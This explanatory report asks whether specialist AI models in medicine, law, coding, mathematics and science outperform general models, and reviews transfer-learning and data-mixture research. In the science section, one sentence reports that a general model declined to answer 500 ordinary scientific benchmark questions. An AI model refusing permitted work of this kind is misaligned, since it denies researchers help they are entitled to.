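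A proper test would compare a general model with a version of it that kept its medical competence but lost its other abilities, using the same patients for both. Comparing a medically tuned model with its own base does part of this, because it holds the network's size and design fixed.

### Medical tuning on the same base

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had tuned on medical data. Both models did two tasks based on patient records. In the first, the model was given a medical term in context and had to choose its definition from five similar ones. In the second, it had to decide whether a term was jargon, meaning a word a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

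The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%. The margins of error overlap, so this shows only that medical tuning brought no visible benefit. The difference was larger in identifying jargon, where the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, and guessing would score 50%. The medical model was also overconfident on both tasks, meaning it was right less often than its stated probabilities implied. This is a problem for doctors because people tend not to check confident answers.

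Of the 368 terms that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary words, such as "addiction" and "tablet", that it labeled as jargon. Deciding what a layperson understands takes world knowledge rather than medical knowledge, so one interpretation is that tuning on medical text weakened the model's ability to predict what other people know. This would matter for a tool that explains medical records to patients.

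But the labels in this task are questionable. Medical experts had marked all the terms, including those the test counts as ordinary, as difficult for people with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to a non-medical one in an online dictionary. When the medical model labeled such a term as jargon, its answer matched the experts' original judgment. The result shows that tuning changed how the model separated jargon from ordinary terms, but it is weaker evidence that the model became worse at the task.

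Keng and Sun also examined which parts of each network contributed directly to its answers. Mostly the same parts mattered in both models, but the medical model relied more heavily on a few that pushed it towards answering "jargon". When they adjusted how much each part counted, its score rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The tuning had apparently changed the emphasis on knowledge the general model already had, not where that knowledge was located. They caution that they studied only one pair of models and that details of UltraMedical's training could account for the difference. They tried to train their own controlled version but could not make one good enough to use.

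MedGemma is the best recent example of medical tuning that helped. In Google's documentation for the first release, the four-billion-parameter MedGemma answered 64.4% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 50.7% for its base model, Gemma 3, at the same size. On multiple-choice questions about microscope images of tissue, MedGemma scored 69.8% and Gemma 3 scored 37.1%. Sellergren and colleagues report that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, and that the most expensive model in their comparison cost about 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma was the exception among the medical models, frequently coming second.

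The comparison with Gemma 3 is also confounded, because MedGemma's extra training included distillation and reinforcement learning. Still, gains this large are hard to attribute to prompts or presentation. They were also larger for images than for exam questions, which makes sense if tuning helps most with material that a general model has rarely met. A general model has probably been trained on much of the medical text that a developer could add, since so much of it is on the internet, but it is unlikely to have been trained on many labelled slides of diseased tissue.

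## Specialist models in law, coding, mathematics and science

Legal text is abundant, unlike labelled slides of diseased tissue. Courts and legislatures publish so much of it that a general model has probably learned a good deal of law before any developer adapts it for legal work.

### Law

Specialist legal models nevertheless did well at first. *SaulLM-7B* (2024) describes a model made by continuing to pretrain Mistral-7B, a small general model, on legal text. It beat Mistral's own instruction-following model on a version of LegalBench, a collection of short legal tasks such as classifying a trademark. It did so even when its later fine-tuning contained nothing about law, so the pretraining on legal text probably helped. The larger models in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) were built from Mixtral, another general model, and beat GPT-4 on the same test, but they were slightly worse than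 competing general models at following everyday instructions.

General models now hold the top places on LegalBench. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the *LegalBench* page of Vals AI, an independent tester of AI systems, with 88.56%, and the next two models were within 0.3 points. These scores aren't comparable with SaulLM's because they come from different versions of the test.

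The history of Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, shows how quickly a specialist model can lose its lead. In 2024 Harvey and OpenAI trained a custom version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. OpenAI reported that lawyers from ten large firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete. The 97% may overstate the difference in legal skill, since length also swayed the physicians who compared OpenEvidence with general models.

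In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that it was adding models from Anthropic and Google. In less than a year, seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, had outperformed its original system on BigLaw Bench, the company's own test. Harvey said general models had become better at basic legal reasoning, which left it free to work on carrying out tasks and using each firm's own knowledge. It had adapted all seven models to its software, so the scores do not show that general models outperformed the original system unaided. The models also had different weaknesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, drafted well but reasoned poorly about hearsay. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* described a move away from building models towards fine-tuning other companies' models. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, said Harvey also had a commercial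 reason for using several models, which was to avoid depending on a single supplier.

Harvey resumed training models in 2026, this time mainly to teach them how to work. Its Legal Agent Benchmark gives a model a folder of documents and a request of about 50 words, written the way a law firm's partner might write to a junior colleague. Experts divide a good answer into about 50 yes-or-no criteria, and under the strictest scoring a task counts only if the model meets all of them. If a model met each criterion 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 0.96^50, or about 13%, of such tasks. Harvey (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench and 2.5% on the newer Legal Agent Benchmark.

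Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (June 2026) describes how the two companies used reinforcement learning to train GLM-5.1, a general model with public parameters, on legal tasks. After training, the model met 91.3% of the criteria, up from 85.3% and ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It fully completed 12.6% of the tasks, up from 5.9% and second to Opus.

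Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that the model learned to be more exact with numbers, where it used to round 1.9 to 2 in the middle of a calculation. This fixed 243 of roughly 10,000 criteria. The model also learned to always produce the document the task asked for, which fixed another 185, and to invent less material from outside the files, which fixed 70. These habits probably account for much of the net improvement of about 600 criteria, and none of them is knowledge of law.

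Harvey's next model, Tenet, supports the same interpretation. Harvey made it from Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using about 1,750 practice tasks. Tenet completes almost twice as many unseen tasks on Harvey's benchmark as Kimi K3 does, but its scores on tests of legal knowledge barely changed. On one set of hard professional questions, its score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, a statistically insignificant difference. Apparently Kimi K3 already had most of the legal knowledge that these tests measure.

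Harvey's practice tasks have the same structure as its benchmark, which favours Tenet. Tenet also improved on two outside benchmarks that it had not trained on, but Harvey used its own software to run Tenet on one of them. Moving Kimi K3 into that software was enough to raise its score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so some of Tenet's advantage over the published figure for Kimi K3 comes from the software rather than training.

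Training Tenet took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. If the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed, they performed roughly 2 × 10^23 operations, about twice what MIRI's draft treaty would let a developer use to further train an existing model without an exception. A specialist legal model could therefore need an exception even though its developer never trained a general model.

Independent tests show no clear lead for legal products over general models. In October 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But none of the market leaders took part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.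 In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a run of Harvey's agent benchmark from 30 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks first, completing 27.1% of tasks, while Kimi K3 completes 12.9%. Tenet is not on the list, so it is unclear how it compares with the newest general models.

Finance went through a similar change earlier. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch. About half of its training text was general. Within months, other researchers found that GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions in a test of conversations about financial reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was still slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies in financial documents.

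### Coding

The strongest coding models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are general models with a lot of extra training in programming. For a while, OpenAI sold a separate coding line that included GPT-5-Codex, a September 2025 version of GPT-5 with further training on software tasks. In March 2026, the company merged that line's abilities into its main model, GPT-5.4. Smaller companies also start from general models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

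Some developers have come closer to a narrow coding model. StarCoder, from 2023, was trained from scratch on about a trillion tokens of code and the text around it, including comments and discussions of bugs. It solved about 34% of the problems in HumanEval, a test that asks for short functions from precise descriptions. GPT-4 solved 67%, but its training had almost certainly used far more computing power. Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba released in 2025, was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, of which 70% were code. On a test of fixing real bugs, it solved 69.6%, compared with 70.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading general model at the time. Alibaba kept the other 30% of the training data to preserve general and mathematical ability, so Qwen3-Coder's result doesn't show what training on code alone can achieve.

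When a task is precisely described, the main benefit of starting from a general model may be faster training. OpenAI made the first Codex model in 2021 by fine-tuning versions of GPT-3 on public code. OpenAI's researchers found that starting from GPT-3 made the model learn faster, but the finished model was no better than one trained from scratch.

People rarely describe what they want so precisely. Suppose a hotel manager asks a coding model to "stop the booking form accepting fake names". Very little of the reasoning this requires is about code. Writing a rule that rejects certain strings is easy, but a good rule requires knowing that O'Brien has an apostrophe, that some people have only one name, that a guest called Mickey may be real, and that turning away a paying customer is worse than accepting a joke name. A sensible programmer might also ask what problem the fake names are causing,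 and learn that people are reserving rooms and not turning up. The right change would then be to ask for a deposit.

Vague requests are also common in practice. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports. The developers judged that 38% of the reports left out information a programmer would need. OpenAI then removed the faulty tasks to make a fairer test, SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard in the field. This made sense for measuring programming, but it removed much of the guesswork that programmers do at work. A narrow coding model would therefore look better on this test than it would working for a hotel manager. It might still be useful to a professional who writes exact specifications, much as MYCIN was useful to a doctor who supplied the common sense.

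### Mathematics

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, is an impressive narrow reasoner in mathematics. It proves theorems in plane geometry by combining a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of deduction, with a language model of only about 150 million parameters.

Many proofs need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention, so the engine cannot finish them by itself. For instance, one can prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles by drawing a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and the equal angles follow. Choosing what to add is the creative step, because there are infinitely many possible points.

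DeepMind trained the language model to make these choices without using any human proofs. A program drew about a billion random diagrams, and the engine deduced everything it could about each one. For each fact, the program traced which parts of the diagram the proof had used. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the fact, and those points served as examples of useful additions. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, of which about nine million included an addition. When AlphaGeometry tries a new problem, the engine deduces what it can. If the engine gets stuck, the language model adds a point or line, and the two repeat this until they find a proof or run out of time.

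AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The previous best program had solved ten, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone solved 14, and the total rose only to 15 when the researchers had GPT-4 suggest additions to the diagrams. A tiny model trained only on geometry was therefore far better at suggesting additions than the leading general model of the time. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write the whole proof.

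For AlphaGeometry 2, DeepMind trained two language models of about three billion parameters on synthetic geometry, one from scratch and the other after earlier training on mathematical text. The earlier training reduced errors at first, but after about 200 billion tokens there was no difference between the models.

However, AlphaGeometry could not read the olympiad's questions. People had to translate each one into a formal language that could express only about three-quarters of olympiad geometry problems. People also translated the questions for DeepMind's entry in the 2024 contest, which combined AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs a computer can check. The entry solved four of the six problems and reached the silver-medal standard, but it took up to three days on some of them.

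A year later, general models did better. An experimental model from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

The two companies described their models' preparation differently. OpenAI said that it had not used a narrow, task-specific method, and credited general advances in reinforcement learning and in letting a model reason for longer. It also said that it had trained no model specifically for that year's world final in university programming, where its models solved all 12 problems. Gemini was still a general model, but Google disclosed giving it more specialised help. Google had trained it on additional theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added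 hints about olympiad questions to its instructions.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical specialist that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from one of its general models, later also solved five of the six problems. The contest results therefore show that a broad model can excel at mathematics, but not that its breadth was the reason.

By late 2026, AI was solving famous open problems, the best known of which was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A less famous result is the most informative about whether expertise depends on general abilities. In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method, which researchers had sought for decades, for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that OpenAI sells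 to the public. The source of other results is less clear. Anthropic credited an internal model with settling the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, but it is unclear from that description how much of the model's training was mathematical.

Even the clearest of these successes is little evidence of whether a model relies on its broad knowledge while doing specialist work. GPT-6.2 Astra can discuss home cooking, but presumably no step in a proof about networks uses that knowledge. Its breadth may have helped it learn to reason, or the most heavily trained model available may simply have been a general one. General models clearly add the ability to understand a question as a mathematician would write it and to use ideas from any branch of the literature.

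### Science

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared specialist science models directly with general models in *Science Edge Evaluation*. Their benchmark, SEE, appeared in August 2026, and they have since added newer models. Its 1,116 questions cover chemistry, biology and materials science, and come from published papers and laboratory work. In a typical question, a model receives experimental results, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and must decide which conclusions they support. The researchers removed or revised questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

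Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general models. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that the questions require broad visual understanding and flexible reasoning as well as scientific knowledge. They caution that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of differences in size, training or settings.

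All four specialists come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because few other scientific models can handle the images. They began as general models. According to the *Intern-S2-Preview* page from InternLM, the laboratory's model-building group, the smallest is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. SEE comes mostly from researchers at Alibaba, which also makes several of the general models in the comparison.

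Size does not explain the specialists' low scores. The largest of them, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion parameters and scored 16.3%, the lowest of all 28 models. A newer specialist with 35 billion parameters scored 22.0%.

Recency seems to matter much more. The newest specialist, Intern-S2, scored 32.8%, twice as much as Intern-S1-Pro, which dates from March 2026. General models improved just as quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 25.6%, its successor K3 38.7%, and K3.1 Pro 44.2%. That 18.6-point difference between versions of one company's general model is larger than the 12-point gap between the two groups.

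The developers' resources probably matter too. Eleven of the general models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which have some of the largest computing budgets. The other 13 come from Chinese companies and average 31.6% on Han and colleagues' figures. Comparing the specialists with only these 13 cuts the gap from 12 points to less than 7. Leaving out the outdated Intern-S1-Pro as well cuts it to less than 4, and Intern-S2 scores slightly above the Chinese general average. These are rough adjustments to a small sample, but they suggest that most of the gap reflects which models were in each group. However, Han and colleagues counted refusals as errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 500 questions, which lowers the general models' average and makes the gap look smaller.

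Part of what remains may concern eyesight more than science. Han and colleagues also asked every question with the images removed:

| Model | Kind | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | Specialist | 16.3% | 15.6% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | Specialist | 22.0% | 14.2% |
| Intern-S2 | Specialist | 32.8% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | General | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 44.2% | 24.5% |
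| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 54.9% | 31.4% |

Intern-S1-Pro did almost as well without the images, so it was getting hardly any useful information from them. About 40% of these three specialists' mistakes came from relying on familiar science instead of the evidence in the image, compared with a median of 21.5% across all the models. This resembles Karpathy's complaint that models rely too heavily on what they have memorised. Specialist training might have made the problem worse, but the fourth specialist, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, did not make this error unusually often.

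Web search and code execution did little for the best models. When Han and colleagues gave models these tools, Alibaba's small Qwen3.8 Flash improved from 36.6% to 45.5%, but GPT-6 Astra answered only one more question correctly. The strongest models therefore struggled mostly to interpret the evidence.

Intern-S1-Pro came last on SEE but did much better than general models on its developers' own tests. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Intern-S1-Pro* that the model scored 52.5 on a set of tasks about DNA, RNA and protein sequences, while GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. Intern-S1-Pro had trained on data made for these tasks, and the general models presumably had not. MedGemma's large gains on images of tissue probably have the same explanation. A biologist would be right to use Intern-S1-Pro to classify a protein sequence but a different model to interpret a puzzling gel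 image.

Zou and colleagues call their model, Intern-S1-Pro, a "Specializable Generalist" and present it as evidence that general models can beat specialised ones, although another paper classes it as a specialist that loses to general models. It was developed from *Intern-S1* (2025), which was trained on over 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data and kept strong general reasoning. They compared Intern-S1-Pro with a much smaller biological model trained on the same underlying data, which they had reworded for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52.5 to the smaller model's 39.2. It led by 78.1 to 2.6 at predicting how brightly a protein glows, but the smaller model led by 63.1 to 34.5 at identifying families of RNA. Zou and colleagues attribute the overall result to both greater size and stronger general reasoning, but their comparison cannot separate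 the two.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes an experiment with a better control. The researchers left a scientific model of 397 billion parameters unchanged and attached a separate "memory" of four billion parameters, which they had trained on biology. Both networks read the same text and estimate the probability of each possible next token. A small router then decides how much weight, λ, to give the memory:

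p(final) = (1 − λ) × p(main model) + λ × p(memory)

If the main model gives a token a probability of 20%, the memory gives it 80%, and λ is 0.5, the final probability is 50%. The researchers trained the router to raise λ on biological questions and lower it on others. The memory raised the average score on biological sequence tasks from 56.9 to 60.3. The main model is the same in both cases, so the gain must come from the added memory. The gain is fairly small, perhaps because the main model had already learned a lot of biology. The memory supplies only biological knowledge, and the system still relies on the main model to understand the question.

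### Unequal budgets, ages and training

In most of these comparisons, the general model had advantages unrelated to breadth, the largest being computing power. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, over a hundred times as many. If Bloomberg had used as much computing power to train on financial text, GPT-4 might have won by a similar margin, or it might have lost. There probably isn't enough good financial text to make good use of that much computing power, so Bloomberg could not have run this experiment.

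Specialist models also tend to be older than their rivals. Once a suitable general model is available, the developer has to collect data from the field, train the model on that data and test the result, and by then the general model often has a successor. Harvey's original system lost its lead in less than a year, and Kimi's scores on SEE show how much can change between versions.

Differences in the final stages of training are harder to see. SaulLM's developers said that they could not easily match the instruction tuning behind Mixtral and Llama 3, which relied on private data and a lot of computing power. A legal model can therefore score lower than a general one because it mishandles the format of a question, even if it has learned more law. Developers of general models have more money to fix such faults and can spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users.

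SpecialModels have their own advantage because their developers often choose the test. Harvey trained on tasks that resembled its benchmark, and Intern-S1-Pro did best on tasks for which it had training data. A specialist's better score on such a test is mainly evidence that training on similar tasks improves performance.

When a general model beats a specialist, there are so many confounds that the result is weak evidence that expertise depends on general ability when the model is used. The content of the task is often a better guide than the score. Interpreting a partner's 50-word request or a hotel manager's complaint clearly takes some understanding of people, but AlphaGeometry showed that suggesting a useful point in a geometric diagram does not. For tasks between these extremes, comparing existing products can't settle the question, because no company appears to have spent the budget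 of a leading general model on law or chemistry alone.

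## Whether a narrow skill can be learned from narrow data

Small networks allow cleaner tests than commercial products do, because researchers can change the training data and keep almost everything else the same. The parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, which takes this approach, is the clearest demonstration that a network can need broader training to learn a narrow skill.

### The parity experiment

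A string of ones and zeros has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, and even parity otherwise. Each input in the experiment combines a random string of task bits with control bits that determine which positions in that string count. Each control bit has its own fixed set of positions. If only one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of the task bits at its positions. If several are on, it is the parity of the task bits at all their positions together. The network isn't given these positions, so it has to learn them from examples with correct answers.

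Suppose there are two control bits and four task bits. The first control bit covers the first and third positions, and the second covers the second and fourth. If the task bits are 1101, the answers are:

| Control bits | Positions that count | Ones among them | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First and third | 1 | Odd |
| 01 | Second and fourth | 2 | Even |
| 11 | All four | 3 | Odd |

A network that has learned both simple tasks only has to put their answers together to get the combined answer. For example, an odd number plus an even number is odd.

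The real experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits, each covering four positions, so the combined task covers 16. The combined task made up only a fifth of the examples in the mixed data. The 27 networks that learned it from that data were therefore trained on far fewer examples of it than the 40 that failed without the simple tasks.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks most of the right positions still does no better than chance. Even with 15 of the 16 correct, the missing bit changes the answer half the time, so the network's errors give very little indication of which positions to try next. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Networks don't search through these one by one, but the numbers give a rough idea of the difference in difficulty. Once a network has learned the four simple tasks,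 the combined task is a parity of four answers instead of 16 bits.

If this explanation is right, networks should do better when they have enough layers to compute the simple answers before combining them, and Michaud and colleagues found that they do. Networks with two hidden layers, or intermediate stages of calculation, succeeded in 27 of 40 runs and learned quickly. Networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 19 runs and learned more slowly, and making that layer wider did not help. But these networks still learned faster than networks trained only on the combined task, so the simple tasks apparently help in some other way too.

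This training is broad only in a limited sense, because every added task is a component of the target, much as arithmetic is part of algebra. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of the problem in which no task is part of another. In its mathematical model, a network learns each skill separately, at a speed that depends on that skill's share of the data. Adding examples of other skills does not help.

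Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, offer a formula that covers both cases. The time T that a network needs to learn a skill is roughly

T ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of training examples that require the skill, and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. They give the example of calculating x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square numbers, since it only has to square three times. Broad data speeds up learning if it contains prerequisites that lower κ. It also tends to lower p, because fewer of the examples concern the target skill. On this account, whether breadth helps depends on which effect is larger.

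Michaud and colleagues concede that their task is contrived, and most real tasks are probably easier to learn than parity. A doctor who considers half the relevant facts about a patient will usually do better than one who considers none, so a network learning to diagnose would get useful feedback long before it mastered the whole task.

### Shrinking a general model

Michaud and colleagues also tested a realistic task, predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. They compared three ways of making a small model for this purpose:

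- **Training from scratch:** they trained new models of nine different sizes on Python files alone.
- **Distillation:** they trained new models to imitate the predictions that a general model with eight billion parameters made on Python files.
- **Pruning and retraining:** they deleted much of Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and trained the rest on Python files.

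Among models of the same size trained on the same amount of Python data, the pruned models made the smallest errors. One of them matched the original Llama's accuracy on Python after about 5,400 training steps. If each step used as many tokens as in the other runs, that took roughly 350 million tokens. The researchers call the overall result tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each model.

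This is evidence that starting from a general model reduces the training needed to predict Python. It doesn't show that a general model is necessary, since the models trained only on Python also learned to predict it. The reduction also depends on already having Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta trained on up to nine trillion tokens, about 25,000 times as many as the retraining used.

It is also unclear whether breadth gave the pruned models their head start. Llama had presumably already been trained on a great deal of Python. It was also larger than the models pruned from it, and starting with a larger network may help by itself. In a simpler test, Michaud and colleagues made small networks that recognise handwritten even digits. With fewer than about 25 neurons, only networks pruned from a much larger one consistently reached 97% accuracy. The larger network had also learned the odd digits, but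 that seems unlikely to explain the difference. A better test of breadth would prune two models of the same size, one trained on general text and the other on the same amount of code.

Once Llama was retrained, deleting random parts had worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. The head start therefore did not depend on keeping particular "Python" parts. Skills were often entangled in the parity networks too.

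### How much field data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving from general training in units of field data. Working at OpenAI, they trained models of many sizes on Python, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

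D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python that the pretrained model received, and N is its number of parameters, excluding those for vocabulary and word position. The researchers fitted the constants k, α and β to their results. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters given 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38. That is about 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or 142 million characters, so pretraining on English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received. The researchers' graph shows about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide.

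The benefit shrinks relative to the field data as that data grows. With 30 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, the formula gives a multiple of only about 11. Larger models benefit more, since making the model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, slightly more than a hundredfold increase in Python would. Pretraining is therefore most valuable when the model is large and there is little field data, as is the case for many developers of specialist models.

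When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the same model's D_T was about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as with English alone. Hernandez and colleagues had expected these other languages to help even more. They concluded that training entirely on the target material is best when there is enough of it.

Most of the benefit that English text gave the models on Python must have come from something other than Python already mixed into that text. Before any deliberate training on Python, the larger models performed as if they had already seen an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. The researchers then added that much Python to the text. If the text had already contained the same amount, the amount the models seemed to have seen should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5.

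When Python data was abundant, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch, and the pretrained ones could not catch up even with far more data. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and caution that larger models or better-tuned training might avoid it.

A formula that converts pretraining into an equivalent amount of field data measures dependence by how much more field data a model would need without pretraining. This assumes that enough field data could replace pretraining. The assumption is realistic for Python, because the team had 22 billion characters of it. But a hospital with 300,000 characters of notes on a rare disease cannot find 475 times as many patients. For that hospital, general pretraining may be necessary in practice even if a model could in principle learn the skill without it.

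The 2021 formula doesn't include the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested one that does:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the model's error on the field's data, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of field data, and E is the error that would remain however good the model became. A, α and β are again fitted constants, with different values from those in the earlier formula. As pretraining increases, the term with p shrinks towards zero, but G, which Barnett calls the "transfer gap", does not. G represents error that more pretraining cannot remove, though more field data can reduce it.

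Barnett fitted this formula to results from fine-tuning a general model with 2.8 billion parameters on five kinds of data. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in a fictional universe. With unlimited pretraining and 1,000 items of field data, the formula predicts an error 0.11 above the minimum for the papers and 1.10 above it for the biographies. This difference is plausible because the model had already trained on older mathematics papers, whereas text about the real world doesn't contain the details of invented people's lives. Much of the knowledge in a hospital's records or a law firm's files is similarly specific to that hospital or firm.

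The gap was smaller for a cat's genome than for a statistics textbook, although the model had learned mostly from text. Barnett suggests that the genome contained little that any model could learn, so training on data from the field could not reduce the error much. A small gap therefore does not always mean that general training has taught a model the field.

Pretraining on specialized data can also reduce the amount of task data a model needs. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the approach of Hernandez and colleagues to models pretrained on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. On all six tasks, these models needed less task data than models trained from scratch, and the saving was largest when the task resembled the pretraining. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) finds that training on one category of medical image can help with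 a second category more than training on the second helps with the first. At one training budget, a mixture chosen to take advantage of this had an average error of 0.045, compared with 0.067 for a mixture with equal shares of each category. A field with plenty of data in standard formats can therefore use its own data for pretraining.

### A coding model that learned from textbooks

Another way to reduce the need for data is to improve its quality. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) that ordinary code from the internet is poor teaching material. Much of it sets options or defines constants, and many files make little sense on their own. The researchers wanted a model to learn from something closer to a good textbook.

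The researchers began with existing Python code and programming discussions. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their value to a student, and they used these ratings to train a filter that selected six billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, along with about 180 million tokens of short exercises and solutions.

The resulting model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters. After training on the filtered code and textbooks, it solved 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, compared with about 34% for StarCoder. After further training on the exercises, it solved 50.6%, slightly more than the 47% reported for GPT-3.5, which had written the exercises. StarCoder was 12 times larger and had trained on a trillion tokens, while phi-1 went through a dataset of about seven billion tokens roughly eight times.

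The exercises had the same format as HumanEval, which could have inflated the score. To check, the researchers removed more than 40% of the exercises, including any that even loosely resembled a test problem, and trained the model again. It still solved 45.1%, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with a more favourable prompt. But that lead came from problems similar to the original exercises. On the 48 problems without a close match, the retrained phi-1 solved 27% and StarCoder 31%. A separate team wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, on which phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, as graded by GPT-4. On unfamiliar problems, phi-1 was therefore about as good as StarCoder, with less than 1% of the data.

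Phi-1's weaknesses closely match the gaps in its training data. It worked only in Python, had less knowledge of uncommon software packages, and performed substantially worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes. The hotel manager who wants to stop fake names would need to write the request carefully, and the reply would probably still not include a question about what problem the names were causing.

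The training data was narrow in subject, but it included a lot of English, because textbooks explain things in prose. Some of it also came from general models. GPT-3.5 had to learn programming from a broad collection of text before it could write lessons about it, so phi-1 is evidence that a specialist model can be trained without using that collection directly, but not that the collection was unnecessary. People could have written the lessons instead, at much greater expense, and they might have made fewer mistakes, since Gunasekar and colleagues noticed a high error rate in GPT-3.5's material.

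### Pure code or a mixture?

Developers of coding models often mix other material into their training data. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, compared three mixtures for a model with seven billion parameters:

| Code : text : mathematics | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (coding) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
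| 100 : 0 : 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| 85 : 10 : 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 48.9 |
| 70 : 20 : 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 55.0 |

Pure code scored highest on both measures of coding, 1.5 to 2 points above the last mixture. Hui and colleagues write that the last mixture outperformed the others, but it won on the overall average because it was much better at mathematics and general questions. Their figures therefore do not support their suggestion that enough text and mathematics may improve coding. Still, the mixture was only slightly worse at coding, so a company selling a coding assistant had good reason to choose it.

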